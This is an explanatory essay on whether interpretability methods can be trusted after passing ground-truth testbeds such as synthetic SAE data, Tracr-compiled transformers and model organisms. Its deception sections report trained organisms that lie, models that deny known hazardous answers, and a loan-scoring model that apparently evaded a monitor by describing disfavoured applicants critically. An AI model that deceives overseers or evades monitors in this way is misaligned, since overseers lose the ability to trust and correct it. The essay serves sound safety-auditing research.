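# Is passing a ground-truth testbed necessary or sufficient for trusting an interpretability method?

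## Methods, testbeds and what a pass can tell you

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what information a neural network holds at each stage of a computation and how that information leads to an output. People who work on AI safety want this knowledge because a model can respond acceptably to everything a tester tries and still behave badly in situations nobody tried.

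An interpretability method takes a model's weights (the numbers that training fixes) or its activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes an input) and returns a claim about what the model represents or computes. Safety auditors, who systematically search models for dangerous properties, may use such a claim and need a reason to believe it. Researchers often first try the method on a testbed, which is a model or data set whose relevant inner workings someone already knows. Testers compare the method's answer with this known answer, called the ground truth, to mark it right or wrong. The method passes if it reaches a score that the testers set beforehand as good enough for the intended use.

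The audit is of a different model, the target model, for which nobody has an answer key. The value of a pass depends on transfer, meaning whether the method's performance on the testbed also holds on the target model.

### Activations and features

Interpretability researchers mostly study transformers, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step at layer *l* as

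h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the token's list of numbers after layer *l*. a(l) comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and f(l) comes from its feed-forward part, which transforms the numbers at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a final matrix and rescales the result into a probability for every possible next token. All the numbers along the way are called activations. Since each layer adds to a running total, researchers can ask what any one part contributed to it.

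Anyone with the weights can print these numbers, but working out what they mean is much harder. For the word "dog", they might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" (an example from Rai and colleagues), but nothing labels where each concept is encoded. A single neuron, one unit of the network, often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network holds more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts share the space. Researchers have therefore turned from single neurons to directions, each a weighted combination of many activations. They call a direction, or some other shape in the activations, a feature when it corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the idea that concepts are directions as a useful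 approximation with known counterexamples.

### The methods that recur

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, such as the grammatical role of a word or the presence of deceptive reasoning. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but it doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

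The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final matrix, normally used only after the last layer, to activations from a middle layer, after a standard rescaling. The output ranks the words the model would predict from that point. If words about submarines keep appearing while the model processes a text about gardening, an auditor can investigate why.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. The aim is for each direction to stand for one concept. Training typically minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, plus a penalty for using many directions; some variants cap the number instead. This objective doesn't measure whether a direction stands for a concept, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the resulting directions may have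 no causal role in the model.

Circuit discovery is a search for the components and connections that jointly produce a behaviour. Rai and colleagues give the example of a small language model that continues repeated text. When a passage names "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D", one attention head has recorded that "urs" followed the first "D", and a second head uses that record to raise the probability of "urs". The search produces a diagram, which may cover only part of the computation behind the behaviour.

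In steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text and watches how the text changes. Steering is one kind of intervention, a deliberate change to activations or weights that tests a causal claim. It can also help uncover a hidden behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) add the average difference between a specially trained model's activations and those of the model it came from. They then ask another language model to guess, from the altered text, what the special training was for.

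An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Its developers used it to recover secret words from models trained to give clues about a word without revealing it. Its answers are fluent sentences, which is convenient for an auditor, but fluency alone doesn't show whether an answer is true.

All six are white-box methods, which means they need access to the model's internals. Black-box methods, such as questioning the model and reading its replies, need only inputs and outputs.

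### Why a real model has no answer key

An auditor of ordinary software can check a claim about the program against its source code. The developers of a neural network write the training procedure, but training sets the weights, so they have no design document that describes what the model learned.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) write in *SynthSAEBench* that when an SAE scores badly on a language model, nobody can say why, because nobody knows the model's true features. For the same reason, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) can test whether common SAE scores track real quality only on synthetic models, whose features the researchers chose. Two of the scores can't be tested this way because computing them requires natural text or a real language model.

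For some properties, observing the model's behaviour would provide part of the ground truth, but deception is harder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that evaluating such a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field does not yet have them. Such labels are hard to assign because a model can make the same false statement as a strategic lie, by mistake, or in a role the user asked for.

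Interventions on the real model help, but they don't show that an explanation is complete. For example, researchers have found a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this direction may not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one. An auditor who removed it and saw refusals stop would know that it mattered, but not what else contributed to refusal.

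Testbeds avoid these problems because researchers decide in advance what there is to find. They build a network by hand, generate artificial activations from features they chose, or train a language model to have a known behaviour, called a model organism.

### A network small enough to mark

Take a network with two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

- Unit 1 = A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative
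- Unit 2 = B
- Output = 1 × Unit 1 + 0 × Unit 2

| A | B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network's output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Unit 1 alone determines the output. Unit 2 holds a copy of B but has no effect because its output weight is zero. We know this ground truth for certain because whoever wired the network chose the weights.

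Two methods can be used to identify which hidden units the output depends on. A correlation method compares each unit with the output over the four rows and reports any unit whose correlation is above 0.5. Unit 1 has a correlation of 1 and Unit 2 has a correlation of about 0.58, so the method reports both, and Unit 2 is a false positive. An intervention method sets each unit to zero in turn and reports those whose removal changes the output. Zeroing Unit 1 changes the bottom row's output from 1 to 0, while zeroing Unit 2 changes nothing, so this method correctly reports only Unit 1.

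A probe on the same network would read B off Unit 2 without error. It would correctly show that the network holds a copy of B, but the output does not depend on that copy, and the probe's perfect accuracy would not reveal this.

We can score the two methods only because we know the formula for the output. Without it, we would see only that they disagree about Unit 2. An auditor could reasonably prefer the intervention method, but would be relying on an argument about how interventions work, with no answer key to check it against. That argument gets weaker as networks grow. In a large model, the information may be spread over many units, and when an auditor removes one component, another may compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. Zeroing units one at a time would then miss units that matter, which could not happen in this two-unit network. A perfect score here shows that the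 method can handle idle copies, but it doesn't show whether the method can handle backups, because the testbed has none.

### Necessary, sufficient, and for what

Passing a testbed is strictly necessary for reliability if every reliable method passes it, so that a failure rules a method out. Passing is sufficient if every method that passes is reliable. A testbed can meet either condition without the other. A very easy testbed might fail only hopeless methods, which would make passing necessary but nowhere near sufficient. A very demanding one might fail many reliable methods but pass no unreliable ones, so passing would be sufficient but not necessary. An untested method differs from one that has failed, since other evidence may still support it.

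Whether an interpretability method can be trusted depends on its use, so the score that counts as a pass has to depend on the use too. Suppose an auditor uses a probe for deceptive reasoning to decide which of a hundred thousand transcripts a person should read first. False alarms waste some reading time, and if the probe misses a case, the auditor is no worse off than with a random order. If a second auditor uses the same probe to certify that a model does not deceive its users, a miss could defeat the purpose of the audit. The probe then has to be right that deception is absent, which is much harder to establish. Barez and colleagues draw a similar line for methods that highlight the influential parts of an input. They consider these methods helpful for triage and debugging, but insufficient alone when the auditor needs an explanation of the internal computation.

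### A pass and a failure in odds

It would be surprising if any actual testbed sorted methods perfectly, so the practical question is how far a result should move an auditor's opinion. Bayes' rule gives the answer in a convenient form:

odds after the result = odds before × (how often reliable methods get this result ÷ how often unreliable methods get it)

Suppose 9 in 10 reliable methods pass a certain testbed, and 6 in 10 unreliable ones also pass (these figures are invented for illustration). A pass multiplies the odds that a method is reliable by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. An auditor who began at even odds would put the probability that the method is reliable at 60% after a pass and 20% after a failure.

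Counting cases gives the same result. If 100 of 200 methods are reliable, and 90 of the reliable ones and 60 of the unreliable ones pass, then 90 of the 150 methods that pass are reliable. Of the 50 that fail, 10 are reliable.

On these figures, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, because unreliable methods pass so often. An auditor who thought a method had a 20% chance of being reliable would raise that to about 27% after a pass. Going from 50% to 95% would take eight passes in a row, assuming each was independent evidence. Eight testbeds built to the same recipe would provide far less evidence, since a method that benefits from a quirk in one would probably benefit from it in the others.

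Passing a testbed is strictly necessary if every reliable method passes, so a failure rules out reliability. It is strictly sufficient if no unreliable method passes, so a single pass establishes reliability. If reliable and unreliable methods pass at the same rate, the result is no evidence either way, however high the scores. If unreliable methods pass more often, a pass is evidence against reliability.

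### Three positions on what testbeds are worth

Researchers disagree about where real testbeds fall between these settings. Some treat a testbed as a minimum check. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this view of SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations that they generate from 16,384 known features. Every feature is a direction, which is the situation SAEs are designed for. They call the benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test" because an SAE design that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, reason the same way about small language models that they trained to follow hidden decision rules. They say that success on these models does not guarantee success on harder tasks, and they find it concerning that most white-box methods did no better than a baseline that used only samples of the model's answers.

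On the minimum-check view, reliable methods almost always pass the testbed, but unreliable ones may pass at any rate. This view depends on the testbed being easier than the target model in every way that matters to the method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim somewhat more than a minimum check. Their artificial data reproduces several patterns already seen in SAEs on language models, including designs that reconstruct activations well but recover features poorly, and they take this as evidence that results on the benchmark carry over.

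Others doubt that a pass gives any assurance about real models. Szablewski and colleagues, who come closest to this view among recent experimenters, trained 61 small model organisms using seven training methods and matched the strength of the hidden behaviour within each family of models. They found that the success of interpretability methods still depended heavily on how the organism was built. If a score does not carry over between organisms with the same behaviour, we have little reason to expect it to carry over to a model that acquired its behaviour in ordinary training. Model size is another concern, and the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists transfer from small models to the most capable systems as uncertain.

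Someone can hold the no-assurance position while accepting that the two pass rates may differ. Nobody knows these rates for reliability on real models, so an auditor has no figure to multiply by. Szablewski and colleagues limit their doubts to current model organisms. They recommend that developers test each method on organisms from many different recipes, which would make little sense if no testbed could ever be informative.

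The remaining position is that unrealistic testbeds mislead in both directions, and Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) state it best in *How to train your model organism*. A model organism can be too easy a test if its training leaves an obvious signature in the activations, because a method may pass by detecting that signature. Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow set of examples can have this effect. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, urge similar care in extrapolating from such models, though they note that some future misaligned models may share the peculiarities of these models.

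An organism can also be too hard a test because training damaged it. Wang and colleagues compare two organisms that show the same hidden behaviour about 71% of the time. One still answers ordinary questions normally, while the other lapses into repetition. The logit lens reveals words related to the behaviour more often in the healthy organism. A tester who had only the damaged one might have rejected the method because of a fault in the testbed. Wang and colleagues note that their evidence linking an organism's health to a method's success is correlational.

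Both faults can occur together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that damage cuts the pass rate of reliable methods from 9 in 10 to 5 in 10, while an obvious signature keeps the pass rate of unreliable methods at 6 in 10. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method is reliable by about 0.83, and a failure multiplies them by 1.25, so an auditor who treats a pass as evidence of reliability gains confidence when they should lose it. To repair testbeds, Wang and colleagues propose that developers compare each organism with the model it came from before anyone uses it to judge a method. The comparison would cover general knowledge, conversation quality, and the naturalness of the organism's reasoning and activations.

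## Stating what the method has to show

Before testing a method, an auditor has to write down the claim the audit needs, because a method can be reliable for one claim and useless for another that sounds similar. For instance, the probe on the two-unit network correctly showed what information the network held, but it could not show what drove the output.

### Four claims and what each needs from a testbed

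Suppose the target model refuses some harmful requests, and an auditor wants to know how. The auditor could make at least four different claims.

| Claim | Example | What a testbed must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: the activations contain the concept | A probe can tell from a middle layer whether the model will refuse | Correct labels for the concept, and inputs in which it varies separately from the wording |
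| Used: the output depends on the concept | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses | Some concepts that affect the output, and others that are readable but idle |
| Mechanism: this computation produces the behaviour | These components, connected in this way, produce the refusals | Fully known wiring, including backup and dormant routes |
| Absent: the model has nothing of a given kind | No secret phrase switches the refusals off | Models that have the thing in every form the claim rules out, and models without it |

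Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, also use refusal to show how little each kind of result supports. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows that refusal can be read there, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusals. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, the auditor can report that effect for the prompts tried, but can't yet claim to have found the refusal mechanism or expect the effect to hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

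Earlier work has shown that a property can be readable from a model that doesn't use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the models started with, and accuracy fell to just over 60% when they started from random ones. A testbed for whether a method identifies what a model uses has to include properties like this, which are readable but don't help with the task.

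More recent evidence comes from a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the model's activations into SAE features and ranked them twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by effect on the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were only on the probe list flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on half of the data and measured the flips on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the direction of the gap is better established than its size.

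A model can also use information that is hard for a probe to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this in image models that count objects, where middle-layer activations affect the predicted count although a probe can barely read the count from them. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use that information.

A successful intervention is not enough to move from the claim that a component is used to the claim that it is the mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When experimenters suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so that result alone exaggerates the region's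 role. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which operation a component is supposed to perform, then predict what an intervention should affect and what it should leave unchanged.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes to match the first run. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that a patch can reproduce an output through components that are disconnected or dormant in normal operation. A mechanistic claim is about what the unmodified model computes, so a method that reports such a route is wrong even though its intervention worked. A testbed can expose this error only if it contains a dormant route and its scoring counts reporting that route as a mistake.

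For a claim of absence, the number that matters is how often the method misses something that is there. The auditor has to spell out "of a given kind", because nobody can measure the misses for a kind that nobody has built. (Confirming absence on the target model is harder again.)

### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Describing something as "used" or as a "mechanism" makes a causal claim. A measurement supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, which economists and statisticians call identification assumptions. For example, to conclude from a patching experiment that a set of components carries out a task, a researcher has to assume that the patch didn't activate a normally inactive pathway and that nothing outside the set contributes. A large change in the output doesn't test either assumption.

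Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether interpretability papers state the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. They first examined ten papers, chosen to cover circuit discovery, SAEs, probing and causal abstraction (matching a network's internals to a simpler causal model). One person coded the papers, searching the main text as well as the abstract. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed some assumptions in passing, and four stated none. Five papers treated a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as settling the causal question, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept validation separate from the causal question.

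Two coders then independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They found that 19 papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions under a strict rule for settling disagreements, and 26 did under a permissive one. On the strict count, this happened in all six SAE papers but in only two of the seven on activation patching, where critics had already published well-known failures.

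Lin and Liu warn that the exact counts depend on the coding rules, and that neither sample can show how common the problem is in the field. Agreement between the coders was poor on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found a section in the body of a paper. The evidence for missing sections therefore comes from the first ten papers.

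The remedy they propose doesn't depend on the counts. It asks authors to:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that is meant to support a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes without it, or say what finding would count against it;
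5. discuss what happens to the conclusions if the assumptions fail.

One objection is that interpretability is engineering and needs no theory of causes. Lin and Liu reply that authors who avoid causal language would be exempt. They accept that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests. The list has a more practical use for an auditor, who can work out from each assumption a case that the testbed should include. To test the assumption that nothing outside the set contributes, the testbed needs a backup component, which the two-unit network lacked.

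### What counts as an example of deception

A more basic difficulty in testing a deception detector is deciding which examples are deceptive. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a transcript as strategically deceptive, a tester has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

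Their first worry is that a conditioned response can look the same as deception. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may be trying to mislead its owner, or may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably also acting from habit. Smith and colleagues find another case harder to judge. Developers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It could have planned this, or training could have instilled a reflex. Smith and colleagues would guess a reflex, because the training was so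 narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell.

Role-play is another source of doubt. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach in the style of a novel, even describing its rigid posture. MASK's procedure would count this as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience. Most of the models that Smith and colleagues asked judged most MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. The question itself may have led the models to doubt the prompts. But when the experimenters asked Gemini only to guess the prompt writer's job, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

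A wrong answer can also come from an awkward instruction. In an early version of another data set, a user said that the correct answer to a biology question would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter followed by an explanation that the error was deliberate, so it was probably not an attempt to deceive the user.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues instructed Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to persuade the model otherwise. When they instead used "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini went back to its own identity once they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, a tester would be wrong to label "I am Qwen" a lie, because the model believes it, even though it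 is false.

### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think all five have some value and that none removes the difficulty.

The first is to look for statements the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. Examples are easier to produce this way, and Smith and colleagues call the approach promising. But the tester still has to establish what the model believes, and conditioned responses, role-play and altered beliefs cause the same problems as before.

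Testers can also take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the reasoning includes a plan to deceive, the label is generally clear. Smith and colleagues accept this approach for current models but consider it incomplete. A detector that catches only deception the model has written out could still pass such a test, and more capable models may stop writing such plans down.

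Training a model organism to hold a known belief and lie about it gives the developer ground truth only if the training worked. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about this approach at first, then decided that checking whether the training had worked raises the same question of what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, followed this up with a survey of seven families of openly available organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One organism, trained to believe that its user was female and to deny knowing this, still assumed a male user 23% of the time.

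Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 organisms whose written reasoning states the hidden belief while their answers deny it. To test whether a belief about the user's gender generalized beyond the training examples, they set new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on another. This is better evidence than earlier organisms gave, but Cooney and colleagues point out that it is circular, because proving that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection. The testbed can therefore only include lies that some method can detect.

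A fourth option is to study naturally occurring deception, especially in models that act as agents. An agent's actions can contradict what it tells people, which is better evidence of what it believes than two conflicting statements. Smith and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this work, though they expect natural cases to have more rival explanations than constructed ones and to be at least as hard to label.

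The last is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could currently check whether it does, though they don't claim that the approach will fail. A developer who might pause a deployment because of a detector's alarm first needs to see that the detector works on strategic deception.

### A perfect answer key for the wrong property

So a testbed can test the wrong thing even if all its labels are correct. The developer of the model that misleads Alice knows exactly which answers the trigger produced. But a detector could match all of those labels by picking up the trained reflex, and its perfect score wouldn't show whether it can detect a model that deceives people for a purpose.

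Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, use an invented data set to show how this can arise. In it, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron in a translation model fires for these people and makes the model choose a masculine word. If the neuron stands for "doctor", the model is biased because it is inferring gender from profession, but if it stands for "male", there may be nothing wrong. Both readings fit every example, so no score on this data could distinguish between them.

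The same thing happens in real tests of lie detectors. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined a data set in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. One Llama model told 139 lies, of which 125 were denials of knowledge. Scoring every denial as a lie, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916 (the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest answer, with ties counted as half). Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Detectors built from the activations of deceptive and honest role-play characters now did no better on this model than random directions. They had mostly been responding to the wording of a denial. The remaining lies and honest denials still answer different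 questions, so a detector might respond to the topic.

### A claim sheet for a deception detector

An auditor can catch some of these mismatches in advance by writing down the claim, its intended use, which error would be harmful, the label a test would need, and the label available. In the invented example below, a company wants to release a model that writes software and reports on its own work, and an auditor has a probe that is supposed to detect deception. The sheet covers two possible uses of the probe.

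| | Sorting transcripts for review | Supporting a decision to release |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Reports that the probe scores highly are more often false than other reports | The model does not strategically deceive its developers about its work |
| Intended use | Choose which transcripts people read first | Serve as a main reason to believe the model is safe to release |
| Costly error | Reviewers waste time on false alarms and reach some false reports late | The probe misses deception, and the company releases the model |
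| Label needed | Whether each report is false | Whether the model knew a report was false and meant to mislead, with honest mistakes and role-play as contrasts |
| Label available | Yes, if reviewers compare the reports with logs and test results | Only in part: instructed lies, trained organisms, and cases where the written reasoning states the intention |

The left-hand column is close to what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope for lie detectors, that they can be one auditing tool among several. A detector may be useful for that purpose even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. The right-hand column corresponds to their strong hope, that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that the model has at least a 95% probability of not believing it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible but think the strong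 one is well beyond what current methods can achieve.

The sheet also shows where an auditor might be tempted to substitute one kind of deception for another, by testing the probe on instructed lies and entering a good score as support for the claim on the right. To use the existing labels, the auditor would have to narrow that claim to deception that the model spells out in its reasoning, and someone who reads the reasoning could look for those cases without a probe. A probe would add most for deception that the model never puts into words, but the auditor has no trustworthy labels to test it on those cases.

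## Choosing a testbed with a known answer

Once the auditor has written down the claim, they need a testbed whose known answer covers it. Besides artificial activations and model organisms, researchers use programs compiled into a transformer's weights and networks trained to follow a known algorithm. These four kinds of testbed differ in how much of the mechanism researchers know. They know the full circuit of a compiled program, but such programs handle only toy tasks. A language model with a planted behaviour writes fluent English, but researchers don't know the circuit that produces the behaviour.

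### Programs compiled into weights

RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program works on sequences, such as the tokens of an input or their positions. An elementwise operation changes each entry separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", together move information between positions, as an attention head does. For each position, "select" specifies which positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages the values found there.

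Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns such programs into the weights of a working transformer. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over them. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

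Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. Work out every value each node could take, given the vocabulary and the maximum input length.
3. Turn each elementwise node into a feed-forward block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head.
4. Assign these components to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
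5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the activations, which no other variable may use.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

For this program, the activations have 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the token, its position and a constant, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. A feed-forward layer reads the token dimensions and writes 1 into is_x wherever the token is "x". The next attention head gives each selected position a score of 1 and every other position 0. The compiler multiplies these scores by 100, so the softmax divides practically all the attention equally among the selected positions. At the "c", the head gives a third of its attention to each of "x", "a" and "c", and writes 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3 into frac_prevs. The model also has an attention layer at the start and a feed-forward layer at the end that do nothing, because its design requires the two types to alternate.

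Here we know what each dimension holds and what each component does, so we can mark a probe, an intervention or a circuit diagram right or wrong. Some information that a probe can read doesn't even affect the output. For example, a probe could tell "a" from "c", but the program only checks whether a token is "x".

Compiled models are also very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, so printing the activations is often enough to understand the computation, and an SAE has nothing to separate. An attention head either attends to a position or ignores it, and the model outputs a definite answer, whereas a language model outputs probabilities. Methods that produce words, such as activation oracles, have no language to work with. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a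 full validation".

They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. The program above still worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting program also reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean they pointed the same way). The compiled model had used a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, whereas the compressed one stored the place as a single number. The answer key was therefore no longer exactly right, and the accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

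Writing RASP by hand is slow, which has limited how many such models exist. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, provide 121 programs with their compiled transformers. GPT-4 wrote 49 of them correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest. Their checks on a generated program were that it:

- ran without errors;
- matched a Python version on 1,000 inputs;
- passed Tracr's own validator;
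- compiled into weights;
- still gave the right answers on the same inputs as a finished transformer.

Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, though the longest uses 43, and the largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

Thurnherr and Scheurer reason that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so compiled models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, since a method might rely on something that real models have and compiled models lack. SAEs seem to be such a method, so we should not reject an SAE for failing on compiled models.

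### Full marks on compiled circuits

Tracr models suit circuit discovery best, and the published scores are mostly perfect. One method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), works backwards from the output and removes each edge, or connection between components, that makes little difference. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that ACDC recovered the circuits of two compiled programs, with 10 and 15 edges, without a mistake. Another method, which looks for circuits using SAEs, reached an AUROC of 1.0 on four programs in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024). (Here AUROC compares parts of the circuit with parts outside it.)

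Even for these circuits, the right answer depends on how edges are removed. A researcher can set an edge's value to zero or replace it with the value from another input. If an edge carries the same value on every input, zeroing it may change the output, but replacing it cannot. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes a test of three discovery methods on the same two programs that ACDC had solved. All three recovered the circuits perfectly when the answer key assumed the same kind of removal as the method, but not otherwise. A tester therefore has to choose the kind of removal before scoring. If every method then scores perfectly, the testbed cannot rank them, though it could still catch a badly broken one.

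### Networks trained to follow a known algorithm

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, tried to build models whose circuits are known but whose weights look more like those of ordinary training. Of their 86 small transformers, 85 follow Tracr programs. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers proposed for how GPT-2 does indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom threw the ball to" with "Anna".

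The training builds on interchange intervention training, a technique from Geiger and colleagues. The researchers first assign each variable in the program to a component of the network, such as an attention head or a feed-forward layer. They then run the network on a base input *b*, but replace the activations of one assigned component with those from a source input *s*. They make the same swap in the program, and training penalises any difference between the two outputs:

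L(interchange) = Σ over *b*, *s* of Loss( P(*b*; V ← *s*), N(*b*; Π(V) ← *s*) )

P is the program, N is the network, V is a variable and Π(V) is the component assigned to V. The arrow means that the item on its left takes the value it would have on input *s*.

Suppose the program is the one that counts "x" tokens, the base is x, a, c, x and the source is c, c, x, a. The source's marks are 0, 0, 1, 0, so the program outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 when it uses them in place of the base's marks. The network must output the same numbers when the researchers swap the activations of the layer assigned to is_x.

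This leaves a loophole, because components with no assigned variable can still influence the output. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks this way, they found such components. Their strict version adds a second penalty:

L(strict) = Σ over *b*, *s* of Loss( y(*b*), N(*b*; U ← *s*) )

U is a spare component and y(*b*) is the correct answer for the base input. In the example, swapping a spare head must leave the output at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. A third penalty applies to wrong answers when no component is swapped. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main Tracr-based models until they gave the required output on every validation example for both kinds of swap.

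The resulting key is good but less certain than a compiler's. When Gupta and colleagues swapped spare components one at a time in the main models, no component changed more than 9% of the answers on average. When they set components to zero instead, a single spare component in one model changed every answer. They also replaced all the spare components at once with their average values. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification programs, but was only 0% and 52.5% on the two programs that output numbers. (The 0% depends on counting an error of 0.05 as a failure; with an allowance of 0.25, accuracy was about 84%.) Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that zeroing is widely considered unreliable and that large interventions can push any network into abnormal states. We can rely on the key for the kind of swap used in training, but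 less so for other interventions.

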